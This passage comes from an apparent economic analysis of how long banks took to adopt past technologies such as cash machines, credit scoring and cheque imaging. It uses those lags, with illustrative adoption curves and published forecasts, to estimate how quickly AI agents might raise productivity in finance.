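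The branch dispute over cash machines lasted from 1974 to 1996, but it did not affect machines at existing branches, and by 1983 the country had an average of one machine per branch. The dispute therefore explains little of the first 14 years. It may explain more of the slow growth in the next decade, though machine owners also began to charge users in 1996, when the dispute ended. Legal procedure and then the lack of a firm date held back the new scores in mortgages.

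In other cases regulation sped up adoption. The SEC's deadlines moved every broker to a shorter settlement period on the same day. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act probably hastened the adoption of credit scoring. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's 1995 endorsement of credit scores is only partly an example, since it was not law. Check 21 and the 1996 law on cash machines also sped up adoption, but they did so by removing obstacles that earlier rules had created, so crediting regulation with a separate gain would be double counting.

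In other cases, regulation affected where firms used a technology more than when they adopted it. The duty to give refused applicants specific reasons made machine learning easier to use on existing card accounts than on new applications. The court rulings on branches steered banks towards cash machines owned by grocery chains. Indian branch rules of the 1970s left state-owned banks relying on loan officers' judgement of familiar customers. The European Union's AI Act, which is stricter on credit assessment than on fraud detection, may have a similar effect on AI.

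Regulation is the main cause of delay in only two of the fourteen rows, cheque images and the replacement mortgage score. For the mortgage score, it is a cause along with technical work and commercial interests. Regulation was a lesser cause for cash machines and loan decisions, and may be one for unattended agents.

### Old systems, network effects and returns

The other three causes also worked in more than one direction.

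| Cause | Delayed adoption | Sped it up | Steered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old systems | Core replacement, the new mortgage score, AI that needs data from several systems | Shared systems that a supplier updates for many banks at once | Towards tools that run beside the core, such as staff assistants |
| Network effects | Next-day settlement and, probably, the automated clearing house | Magnetic ink, credit bureaux, fraud models that pool banks' data | Towards banks with many branches, in the case of early cash machines |
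| Size of the return | Machine learning in lending, cash machines at quiet sites, cheque images at banks that profited from the float | Card fraud models, mortgage software in the refinancing boom of 1998 | Scoring towards cards first and small businesses last |

A network effect slows adoption until firms share a standard or a date, then speeds it up. Brokers spent decades waiting for each other to move to next-day settlement. Banks converted to magnetic ink within about ten years of choosing it.

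Old systems are the main cause of delay only for core replacement, and a leading cause for AI inside a bank's processes. In most of the earlier cases, firms added the new technology alongside the old systems. A cash machine could record its transactions on tape for the bank to read later, and a fraud model needed only a feed of card purchases. AI agents have less room to work around old systems because they have to read and change records in the core system to complete a customer's request.

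Accounts of slow banks usually give too little weight to returns. The gain in fraud detection was large, and most of the largest card issuers had neural networks within seven years. Lenders are still changing over in loan decisions, where the gain is modest. Cash machines began to spread into shops once owners could charge for their use.

### What the long lags share

In all four of the short lags, a single firm or a powerful body that wanted the change could make the decision. A card issuer could buy a fraud model without asking anyone. The New York Stock Exchange ran the book-entry service for its own members, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac decided which loans they would buy. The technology also worked alongside what firms already used, and firms either saw the gain quickly or, with AI assistants, risked little money. Small-business credit scoring, which most large American banks adopted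 within five to seven years of the general-purpose score's introduction, met the same conditions.

Each of the long lags lacked at least one of these conditions:

- Cheque images and next-day settlement needed the consent of other firms.
- Early computers, cash machines and custom scorecards required a large payment before any return, and a scorecard also required thousands of old loan records.
- Core replacement and machine learning for loans offer an uncertain or modest improvement on something that already works.

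Regulation alone does not explain the long lags, since supervisors also oversaw fraud detection and mortgage lending, where automation spread quickly. Three features recur in the long lags and are rare in the short ones: the need for someone else's consent, a high cost before the first return, and a small advantage over the existing method. This pattern comes from looking at the outcomes first, and with so few cases it is easy to find a rule that fits. The replacement mortgage score offers some independent support, because lenders took it up quickly once they had permission.

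### Biases in the comparison

Every technology in the table worked, and nearly all the older ones became standard. The table omits technologies that banks tried and abandoned, such as the voucher dispensers of 1967 and the Philadelphia Savings Fund Society's supermarket booths. A forecaster at the start would not have known whether a technology would last or be abandoned. The omission makes the lags look shorter, and eventual success more certain, than they would have seemed at the time.

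People who collect cases of delay also tend to remember the notorious ones. Banks presumably adopted many ordinary tools, such as word processors, without leaving much of a record. Leaving those tools out makes the typical lag look longer than it is.

The American evidence probably overstates how long other countries took to adopt technologies that depended on cooperation, because the United States had many thousands of small banks and rules that varied by state. The Netherlands moved away from cheques much earlier. For other technologies, it is less clear that the United States was slower. The European Union is behind on next-day settlement, many of the British institutions in one study never bought a cash machine, and India's state-owned banks were slow to check credit records. Baily and Kane add that many European banks were overstaffed and less productive overall than American ones, so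 quick progress in payments did not mean quick progress in everything.

Hindsight shortens some of the lags, because it lets us count from the version that eventually succeeded. Credit scoring's lag is 21 years, but it would be 38 if we counted from Durand's formulae of 1941. Nobody yet knows which version of AI will succeed, so observers tend to count from the first impressive demonstration, which makes banks look slower now than they did in the past. The date for next-day settlement, by contrast, makes its lag too long, because it marks a plan and not a working system.

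Most of the counts record firms or transactions rather than hours of work, so the lags understate how long a technology takes to have an economic effect. Thirteen years is more likely to be too low than too high as a forecast of how long a technology will take to do half of the work.

### From adoption to productivity

A second lag is the time between firms adopting a technology and its effect appearing in productivity figures, which economists usually measure as output per hour worked. Finance is a good place to look for this lag because banks belong to the most computer-intensive industry group in the United States, according to *The Economic Effects of Technological Progress*, a Federal Reserve review of research on banking.

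Brynjolfsson (1991), in *The Productivity of Information Technology*, describes a 1987 study by R. H. Franke, who found that the spread of computers in American finance coincided with a sharp fall in output per unit of capital and with stagnant output per worker. Franke remained optimistic because steam power had also taken a long time to produce benefits. A 1990 study of two large Canadian banks also found that computers had added little to productivity between 1974 and 1987, though its authors thought the benefits might come later.

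Brynjolfsson reviews four possible explanations for such results. Statistics may miss the benefits, the benefits may arrive late, firms may gain only at each other's expense, or managers may spend the money badly. Banking offers examples of at least the first three. Official statistics counted a midnight withdrawal as one more transaction and did not measure the convenience. Cabot Bank put off reorganising its exceptions department until it was about to install cheque imaging. Companies gained from the float only what their creditors lost.

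Even a good investment can add too little to economic growth to be noticeable. Brynjolfsson estimates that computers and related equipment were worth about 10% of annual American output. If they earned a generous 20% a year, they added 2% to output. Businesses had built up that stock over some 30 years, so the contribution to growth averaged only about 0.06% a year, far less than the economy's ordinary fluctuations.

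### Bank output per hour, 1973 to 2025

Productivity growth in American banks eventually picked up. Furlong (2001), in *Productivity in Banking*, found that output per hour rose 0.7% a year in the ten years before 1983 and 2.8% a year from 1983 to 1999. Baily and Kane give later figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) extends them to 2025.

| Years | Growth in output per hour (% a year) | Version of the official series |
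|---|---|---|
| 1973–83 | 0.7 | Original |
| 1983–99 | 2.8 | Original |
| 1987–95 | 5.06 | Current method |
| 1995–2007 | 3.90 | Current method |
| 2007–18 | 0.12 | Current method |
| 2018–23 | 1.05 | Current method |
| 2019–25 | 1.5 | Current method, revised in August 2026 |

The acceleration came about 14 years after half of American banks had begun using computers and 27 years after SRI's trial. Computers may not have caused it. Furlong notes that regulators had removed most limits on deposit interest rates by 1982. Under those limits, banks had competed with free services and gifts such as toasters, which took extra staff. Afterwards they competed on price, and inefficient banks merged, failed or changed. States also began to let banks expand geographically. Baily and Kane attribute part of the growth up to 2007 to cash machines and electronic payments, and part to bank failures and mergers.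 The timing is consistent with a long delay before computers raised productivity, but also with computers raising it only after competition forced banks to cut staff.

The change of method affects the figures as much as some of the changes in growth do. Royster (2012), in *Improved measures of commercial banking output and productivity*, explains that banks charge for many services through interest rates instead of fees, so nobody can observe the price directly. The Bureau originally counted transactions such as cheques and loans and weighted them by the labour they needed. In 2012 it began to weight them by revenue and added services such as investment banking and loan securitisation. This raised measured growth in bank output between 1987 and 2010 from 2.4% to 3.8% a year, and the 1.4-point difference is larger than the productivity growth recorded for 2018–23. About two-thirds of the revision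 came from the added services, and some of that output was the packaging of mortgages that later went bad.

Bank productivity grew slowly after 2007, even though banks finished the move to cheque images in 2010, at a large saving per cheque. This is awkward for anyone who expects productivity to rise soon after adoption. Baily and Kane attribute the slowdown mainly to the financial crisis and the cautious lending and weak economy that followed. They also note that the Federal Reserve's own cheque processing does not count towards the productivity of commercial banks, so some of the gain from images appeared elsewhere. They are unsure why growth stayed slow after 2018, but think the pandemic is a likely reason.

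Productivity changes over short periods can mislead in either direction. The yearly index in *Labor Productivity for Finance and Insurance*, a series in the Federal Reserve's FRED database, rose 13% in 2009, during the financial crisis, and in 2024 was still 4% below that peak. Output per hour fell 4% in 2020, rose 11% in 2021 and fell 7% in 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since revised these figures, but with swings this large, a single year's change is weak evidence of a trend. The 3.2% rise in output per hour in 2025, when many banks were giving staff AI assistants, is well within the usual variation.

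### Electric motors

The electric motor, which Paul David studied, is the best-known example of a delayed productivity gain. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the gain to the 1920s. Electricity supplied just over 50% of the power in American factories in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Over those ten years, output relative to labour and capital combined grew by more than 5% a year, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year.

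Factory owners had good reason to wait, because replacing a working plant was unprofitable. Many connected an electric motor to the existing shafts and belts, so that each motor drove a group of old machines. The large savings came when firms built new plants with a separate motor for each machine. Without overhead shafts, factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and one department could stop without halting the rest. A bank that adds an AI assistant to an unchanged process, or wraps a new system around an old core, resembles a factory that connected an electric motor to its old shafts.

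The surge had other causes besides motors. Electricity prices had fallen in real terms, partly because utilities had largely escaped regulation by town governments. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages in the 1920s were 50 to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to save labour. The surge in factories began when electrification was about half complete, whereas bank productivity picked up some 14 years after half of banks had computers. Neither interval is reliable enough to use as a rule, because in both cases other large changes came at the same time as the technology.

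### JPMorgan's contract software

One well-documented project shows that automation can be a major success inside a bank without visibly changing productivity. In June 2016 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, began using a machine learning program called COIN, short for Contract Intelligence, to interpret commercial loan agreements. According to ThinkAdvisor (2017), this work had taken lawyers and loan officers 360,000 hours a year, and the program reviewed documents in seconds. ABA Journal's *JPMorgan Chase uses tech to save 360,000 hours of annual work* adds that the bank interpreted 12,000 new contracts a year and that the software reduced loan-servicing mistakes.

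Baily and Kane compare the saving with the size of the bank. If an employee works 1,920 hours a year, 360,000 hours is the work of 187.5 people, or about 0.07% of JPMorgan's 252,539 employees. The bank would need about 13 projects of this size in one year to raise output per hour by 1%, and about 65 every year to match the 5.06% annual growth of 1987–95.

The figure could be too low or too high. Lawyers cost more than the average employee, and if their hours cost four times as much, the saving was about 0.3% of the pay bill. Output per hour also largely excludes the value of fewer mistakes. On the other hand, the 360,000 hours are the bank's own estimate of how long the task used to take. Spread over the 12,000 new contracts alone, that is 30 hours each, so the estimate may include more than a first reading. Any time staff still spend checking the software also reduces the saving.

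The effect on the whole industry is smaller still. Staff at American commercial banks worked about 2.5 billion hours in 2025, according to FRED's *Hours Worked for Finance and Insurance*, so JPMorgan's saving would be 0.014% of the total. Other banks could not all have copied the project quickly. JPMorgan budgeted $9.6 billion for technology in 2017, or 9% of its expected revenue, a share that a Morgan Stanley analyst put at twice the industry average. Baily and Kane expect no large gain across the sector until other banks catch up. They also point out that 2017 was early, so later projects could save much more.

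## What the lags imply for forecasts of AI agents

Suppose AI agents can already do a fixed part of a bank's work. After five years, they will be doing about two-thirds of that work if banks adopt them as fast as lenders adopted mortgage software in the 1990s, and about 7% if banks adopt them as slowly as they adopted computers. Several well-known forecasts of AI's economic effect leave out this adoption lag or are based on a short one.

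### From capability to GDP

A simple forecast multiplies five numbers:

gain(t) = E × D(t) × s × L × W

E is the share of a sector's work that agents can do well enough, and D(t) is the share of that work firms have given to agents by year t. The saving s is the share of staff time an agent saves on each unit of work, after subtracting the time spent checking it. L is labour's share of the sector's costs, and W is the sector's weight in the economy. The result is the extra output the whole economy gets from the same people and equipment, provided the staff whose time is saved do equally valuable work elsewhere.

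In an invented example, agents can do 40% of the work in finance and insurance and save half the time on each task. Labour is 57% of costs, and the sector makes up 7% of the economy, roughly its share in the United States. If firms used agents for all of that work, the sector would save 11.4% of its costs (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.57). That saving equals 0.8% of GDP (0.114 × 0.07), or about $240 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy.

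D(t) has to measure the share of work done with AI, because the share of people who use AI can be much larger. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cites a study of American adults in August 2024. The study found that 40% used generative AI, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. It estimated the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved a quarter of each hour it was used. A forecaster who used 40% for D(t) would have overestimated the effect on productivity at least elevenfold.

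### Where published forecasts put the lag

In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published an influential low estimate of AI's effect on productivity, a 0.66% gain in total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) over a decade. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) lists the four numbers he multiplied: AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, each would save 27% of its labour cost, and labour made up 57% of costs. Their product is 0.7%, close to his published figure. He also gave a lower figure of 0.53%, and *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) lists both. One reason for caution, according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), is that most evidence on savings came from tasks that are fairly easy for AI.

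The 23% is the closest term to a deployment lag in Acemoglu's calculation, but it estimates the share of tasks that would be cheap enough to automate, not how soon firms would automate them. The 2024 paper dropped it on the grounds that language models cost so little to run that almost any task they can do is profitable to automate. It also raised the saving to 61.2%, based on an experiment with translators and a projection of the models available by 2030. The new product is 6.9%, ten times Acemoglu's. The larger saving multiplies the result by 2.3 and dropping the 23% multiplies it by 4.3, so most of the increase comes from removing the only term that resembled a lag. The paper leaves the years after 2030 for the new models to spread, which implies that nearly all firms adopt them in about four years.

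*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a follow-up with consultants, analysts and managers, raised the estimated saving to 175.1%, which makes the ten-year gain about 20%. But a firm can't save more than 100% of a task's cost. If 175.1% means extra output per hour, each task takes 36% of its former time and the saving is 64%. The same multiplication then gives a ten-year gain of about 7%, if firms keep doing the same mix of tasks. The exposure figure is probably too low by now, though, since it dates from 2023 and the GPT-4 generation of models.

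Other forecasts base their timing on AI capability. In *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, the share of work that AI can do rises with computing power until AI can do every task. To describe banks, a model like this needs a separate deployment lag, because a bank may have the computing power and still want a person to approve each payment.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises several estimates. The last column below converts each to a rough ten-year total. The measures differ, so the totals are only loosely comparable.

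| Estimate | Published figure | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 points a year on total factor productivity | 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | 1.5% on GDP by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 | 1.5% |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 0.5 to 1.3 points a year on total factor productivity | 5% to 14% |
| OECD (2025) | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year on labour productivity | 4% to 14% |

Aghion and Bunel's range depends partly on the adoption rate they assume. The Penn Wharton projection reaches only 40% of its 2075 gain by 2035.

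Karger and colleagues also ran their own survey, between October 2025 and February 2026, which separated capability from adoption. They asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030, with a reminder that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay its use. Economists gave a 14% chance to the "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

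| Median forecast of annual US GDP growth | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, all things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Economists, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts, all things considered | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| AI experts, rapid scenario | 3.7% | 5.3% |

Economists gave adoption lags as one reason for caution. If lags were the main reason, their rapid-scenario forecast should rise clearly once firms have had 15 or 20 years to adopt, but it rises by only 0.2 points. The AI experts' forecast rises by 1.6 points, which fits a delay better. The economists may expect a burst of growth in the 2030s that ends by 2045, and the survey did not ask about the years between. They may also expect permanent bottlenecks. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

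AI researchers' forecasts imply a far longer lag. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a Rand Corporation report, compares two medians from a 2023 survey. Researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect all jobs to be fully automated until 2116, 69 years later. That gap measures the time until every job is automated, rather than half of the work. The 2116 date is also unstable, since researchers surveyed a year earlier had put it at 2164.

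Few researchers have fitted a diffusion curve to AI itself. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) found only a few quantitative models, including one of 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland and one of a single financial company. It also cites a study of an American university where AI spread 2.34 times as fast as a standard benchmark. A university's staff and students can start using a chatbot without connecting it to other systems, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast agents would spread in a bank.

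### Three lags and one GDP figure

The logistic curve turns a lag into a deployed share for each year. The parameters below are illustrative, but each is close to one of the historical cases. The last column uses the invented sector above, where full deployment adds 0.8% to GDP.

| Curve | Midpoint | 10–90 span | Nearest case | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | GDP gain after 10 years |
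|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 years | 6 years | Mortgage software | 68% | 99% | Almost 100% | 0.79% |
| Medium | 14 years | 15 years | Computers in banks | 7% | 24% | 85% | 0.19% |
| Long | 30 years | 21 years | Cash machines, up to the 2007 total | Under 1% | 1.5% | 11% | 0.01% |

For the medium curve, the growth rate b is 4.39/15, or 0.293 a year. In year 10 the exponent is −0.293 × (10 − 14), or 1.17, so the share is 1/(1 + e^1.17), or 24%. Multiplying 24% by the full gain of 0.8% gives 0.19% of GDP, or $57 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. The short curve gives $236 billion and the long one less than $4 billion. The medium curve adds about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth over the decade, too little to notice in national statistics.

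The curves fit their cases only loosely. The long curve puts the United States at under 2% of its eventual number of cash machines in 1980, when it had 5%. All three curves are also based on the assumption that agents end up doing all the work they can do. If their share of that work stops at 60%, as the automated share of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's purchases did, every share and GDP figure falls by two-fifths.

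The deployment lag also starts over with each new ability. Suppose agents can do 20% of a sector's work now and another 20% from year five. On the medium curve, they do about 6% of the sector's work in year ten, because automation of the later tasks has had only five years to spread. A forecaster who assumed agents could do all 40% today would get more than 9%.

### The argument for long lags

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. In their account, researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations and laws then adjust. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a research breakthrough does not make a firm rewrite its procedures any faster. Sarma and colleagues call people who expect capable AI soon but a slow transformation "economic skeptics".

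Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on high-stakes decisions resembles the history of loan scoring. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as insurance risk and criminal reoffending, and found that most ran on simple, decades-old statistical models. They attribute this mainly to safety concerns, because developers struggle to foresee how a complex model will fail in use. For example, the hospital software maker Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

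For less risky work, the limits they point to are habits and unwritten knowledge. A company's staff know many things that no document records, so an agent cannot learn them by reading. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, restates another of their limits in the published conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. Developers have to wait for an application to fail in real conditions before it can learn from the failure, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Banks can avoid part of this wait by running an agent on past cases, or alongside staff, as Bank of America ran ERMA in 1956.

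In a newsletter also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor dispute claims that AI is spreading at record speed, arguing that "deployment is not diffusion". OpenAI can give hundreds of millions of people a new model overnight. But almost a year after it released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier software has already captured much of the available gain in most workflows. AI then tends to speed up steps that weren't holding the work back, while regulation and other outside constraints protect the bottlenecks from change. The economist Charles Jones calls these bottlenecks "weak links".

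The broadest historical evidence, which Karger and colleagues cite, is a 2010 study by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn of 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. They found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. That figure is not comparable with the median of 13 years in finance, because it includes the wait for an invention to become useful and many of the countries were poor. Comin and Hobijn also found that countries adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention than older ones, which weakens any forecast for AI that relies on the long-run average.

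### The argument that agents are different

Critics think these comparisons use the wrong technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that AI is more like smartphones, search engines and social media, which took years to spread, than like electricity or the personal computer. On this view, earlier technologies helped people carry out their own decisions, whereas AI does some of the thinking. The essay accepts that institutions are slow, but attributes this to the institutions rather than to AI.

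Agents also need little new equipment because, unlike cash machines, they run on computers and networks the bank already has. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason for AI's fast adoption; another is that people can use it without training. It cites a survey in which the share of American employees using AI at work rose from 20% in 2023 to 40% in 2025. Anthropic sells AI, but Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) also report fast adoption, writing that workers took up chatbots faster than any other new technology. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that leading AI systems have 700 million or more weekly users, but notes that adoption probably remains below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

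Narayanan and Kapoor answer that these figures count users, and that a personal computer cost far more to try than a chatbot. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that their own figure for hours comes from a survey of adults, which misses the work firms send to AI directly from their own software. Such a survey would miss an agent that processes payments overnight, because the agent has no user to answer it.

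An agent may also do some of the work of fitting into a firm. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants before electric motors paid off, but Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* suggests that capable AI might adapt itself to the job. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with a related idea. Skilled workers used to figure out how to apply a new technology in each workplace, and AI could now do some of this and so speed up its own spread. In their data, 77% of business use through a direct software connection followed patterns in which the model completed the task, compared with about half of use on Anthropic's chat website.

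The same report contains the best reply to this argument. Appel and colleagues found that complex uses depended on giving the model the right background information, and that some firms might first need to do costly work on their data. Banks report the same obstacle. An agent can help clean and connect records, but a bank has to give it access first.

Agents also improve while firms are rolling them out. Unlike a bank that bought a cash machine in 1975, a bank that rents a model can switch to a better one without rebuilding every connection. In the formula, E and s then rise for firms that have already deployed. However, the bank may have to test each new version, and a firm that expects a much better agent next year has a reason to wait. Better average performance also does little to make agents suitable for unattended work if they still make rare but expensive mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor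 call this problem the "capability-reliability gap".

Finally, new firms may deploy agents without waiting for established ones. Second Thoughts describes start-ups, or countries with little regulation, using agents to outcompete cautious organisations, much as Uber disregarded taxi laws. The reply is that liability, consumer preference and existing law restrain new firms too. In finance, a firm needs a licence to take deposits, and fintechs were barely ahead of traditional institutions in deploying agents. The critics have better evidence in lending, where nonbank lenders use complex models more than banks do.

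### Evidence from software work

Programmers have adopted AI faster than any other large group of professionals. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest. A year later, *AI is Not Normal Technology* reported that some companies write very little code by hand, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had written about 90% of its own code. GitHub began selling Copilot in 2022, so agents came to write most of the code at these companies within about four years. In May 2026 Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues accepted that evidence was mounting that agents could work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

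Software work has advantages that most bank work lacks. A programmer can test code and learn within minutes whether it works, undo a mistake before any customer sees it, and build the connections an agent needs. AI companies are also especially eager to use their own products. Fraud detection, where automation also spread quickly, had the same quick feedback. Even within finance, the Cambridge survey found that AI was further along in software development than in lending.

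Evidence from the wider economy is closer to the slow view. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that adoption among the largest American listed companies had more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022. Adoption was very fast among technology companies, and slow but accelerating elsewhere. Profits at firms that had integrated AI deeply followed a "J-curve", dipping before they rose, and the study found little effect on productivity. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that firms with access to ChatGPT differed widely in how much their workers used it and for what. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* judged that the American labour market had changed at a normal historical pace in the nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch, and agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor. This evidence mostly predates agents that can work unattended for hours. Two of the three sources also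 describe effects on jobs or output, which would lag even fast adoption.

The two sides are closer on the next ten years than their titles suggest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably nearer the truth on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor write in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. The two sides still disagree about whether agents can take over the slow steps. An agent might map a bank's undocumented software in a week, but it can't sign for the bank's legal responsibilities, and that step would remain unless the law or supervisors' expectations changed.

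### One average for every task

Applying the historical record's median or average lag to all of a bank's work gives the wrong forecast, even if the average is correct. Suppose a third of the work follows each of the three curves above. Their average midpoint is 16 years and their average span is 14.

| Share of work deployed | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One curve with the average midpoint and span | 3% | 13% | 78% |
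| Three separate curves, then averaged | 25% | 41% | 65% |

The single curve is far too low in the first decade because it does not separate out the third of the work that moves quickly, and too high after 20 years because another third has hardly begun. Two people with opposing forecasts could therefore both find support at the same bank, one in the assistants on every desk and the other in the loan department's slow progress.

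It is better to sort tasks by how much a mistake would cost, whether the bank can undo it, and whose consent the bank needs, and then choose a deployment curve for each class. The shares and savings below are invented.

| Class of task | Example | Nearest cases | Curve | Share of the work agents can do | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal drafting | Summarising a file for a colleague | AI assistants, mortgage software | Short | 30% | 20% |
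| Back-office processing | Matching payments, preparing a disputed charge | Bank computers, cheque images | Medium | 40% | 60% |
| Customer decisions | Refusing a loan, closing an account | Machine learning in lending | Long | 20% | 50% |
| Moving money | Sending a large payment | Next-day settlement, core replacement | Long | 10% | 50% |

Drafting saves less time per task in this example because a person still reads and signs the result. With these numbers, after ten years agents are doing 40% of the work they can do, but the sector is getting only 26% of the possible saving because the fast class saves least. The GDP gain is 0.09% after five years, 0.19% after ten and 0.45% after twenty. The medium curve alone happens to give the same gain after ten years, but it gives 0.05% after five and 0.68% after twenty.

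In practice, tasks within a class can differ. One department can hand over some back-office tasks on its own, as card issuers did with fraud screening, while others need changes to the core system. Small refunds move money, but a bank can absorb a few mistakes. Each class also has its own capability date, so the lag for customer decisions may not have started for some products. A forecaster with data on hours, error costs and approvals for 20 kinds of task should use a separate curve for each.

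### What could break the pattern

A deadline can make firms adopt a technology all at once instead of gradually along an S-curve, as the SEC's did for next-day settlement. Supervisors are unlikely to order banks to use agents, but they could set a date for something agents depend on, such as a common data format or a rule on who pays when an agent sends money to the wrong person. The EU's December 2027 date for its high-risk rules may have a similar effect on lending, if banks wait until the requirements are settled and then deploy at about the same time.

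A serious failure could stop banks from giving agents more work. Most banks rent models from the same few suppliers, so a fault in one model could affect many banks at once, unlike TSB's migration, which hurt one bank. If a failure halted adoption for two years, the medium curve would reach 15% after ten years instead of 24%. Some of the delay might last longer if supervisors responded by requiring a person to approve each case. A crisis can also push firms towards automation, as the paperwork crisis of 1968 did to some extent. This could happen with agents if criminals used AI to attack faster than staff could respond.

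New competitors could raise the sector's deployed share even if no established bank changed. Suppose established banks use agents for 7% of the work agents can do, and a new competitor that uses them for 90% wins a tenth of the market. The sector's share becomes 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 7%, or about 15%. The established banks would then have a stronger reason to follow, as small banks did when their local rivals went online. But customers have to be willing to switch, and deposits, mortgages and business accounts tie them to a provider more firmly than a payment app does.

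AI that speeds up AI research would have a less certain effect. It would increase E and s quickly, but would increase D only where poor performance was the obstacle. A bank might then deploy unattended agents for disputed payments years sooner, but move its core system at about the same pace.

### Signs to watch by 2028

Over the next few years, it will be possible to tell whether the lag is short, but hard to tell a medium lag from a long one. If agents became good enough for a given back-office task at the end of 2025, they would be doing 32% of that work at the end of 2028 on the short curve, 4% on the medium curve and less than 1% on the long curve. A survey could miss the difference between the last two. The thresholds below are rough and apply to large banks.

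| What to measure | Short lag, end of 2028 | Medium or long lag, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cases, such as disputed payments, that agents close without approval | About a third | 4% or less |
| Staff needed per million cases, where the mix of cases is stable | Down by a fifth or more | Down by a few per cent |
| Time from a new model's release to live use in a customer process | Under three months | A year or more |
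| Agents that can change records in the core system | Standard in the major vendors' products | Pilots at a few banks |
| Losses from agents' errors, compared with the staff cost saved | Clearly lower, at several banks | Unknown, or as high as the saving |

The one-fifth drop in the second row is about what Cabot Bank's deposit department achieved with cheque imaging in four years. The first row is the most useful because it counts work instead of access, but a bank could inflate it by defining an easy case narrowly. A fair count would include the cases the agent passed to staff and the minutes staff spent on them.

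Revenue at AI companies is a weaker sign. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that the major companies' combined annualised revenue rose more than tenfold in about two years. This growth shows that customers are paying, but not how much work they hand over, and it can understate the growth in use when prices fall.

Official productivity figures will probably not settle the question by 2028 either. On the short curve, the hypothetical sector would have saved about 3.7% of its costs after three years, or a little over 1% a year. Output per hour in American banking has risen or fallen by several times that in a single year.
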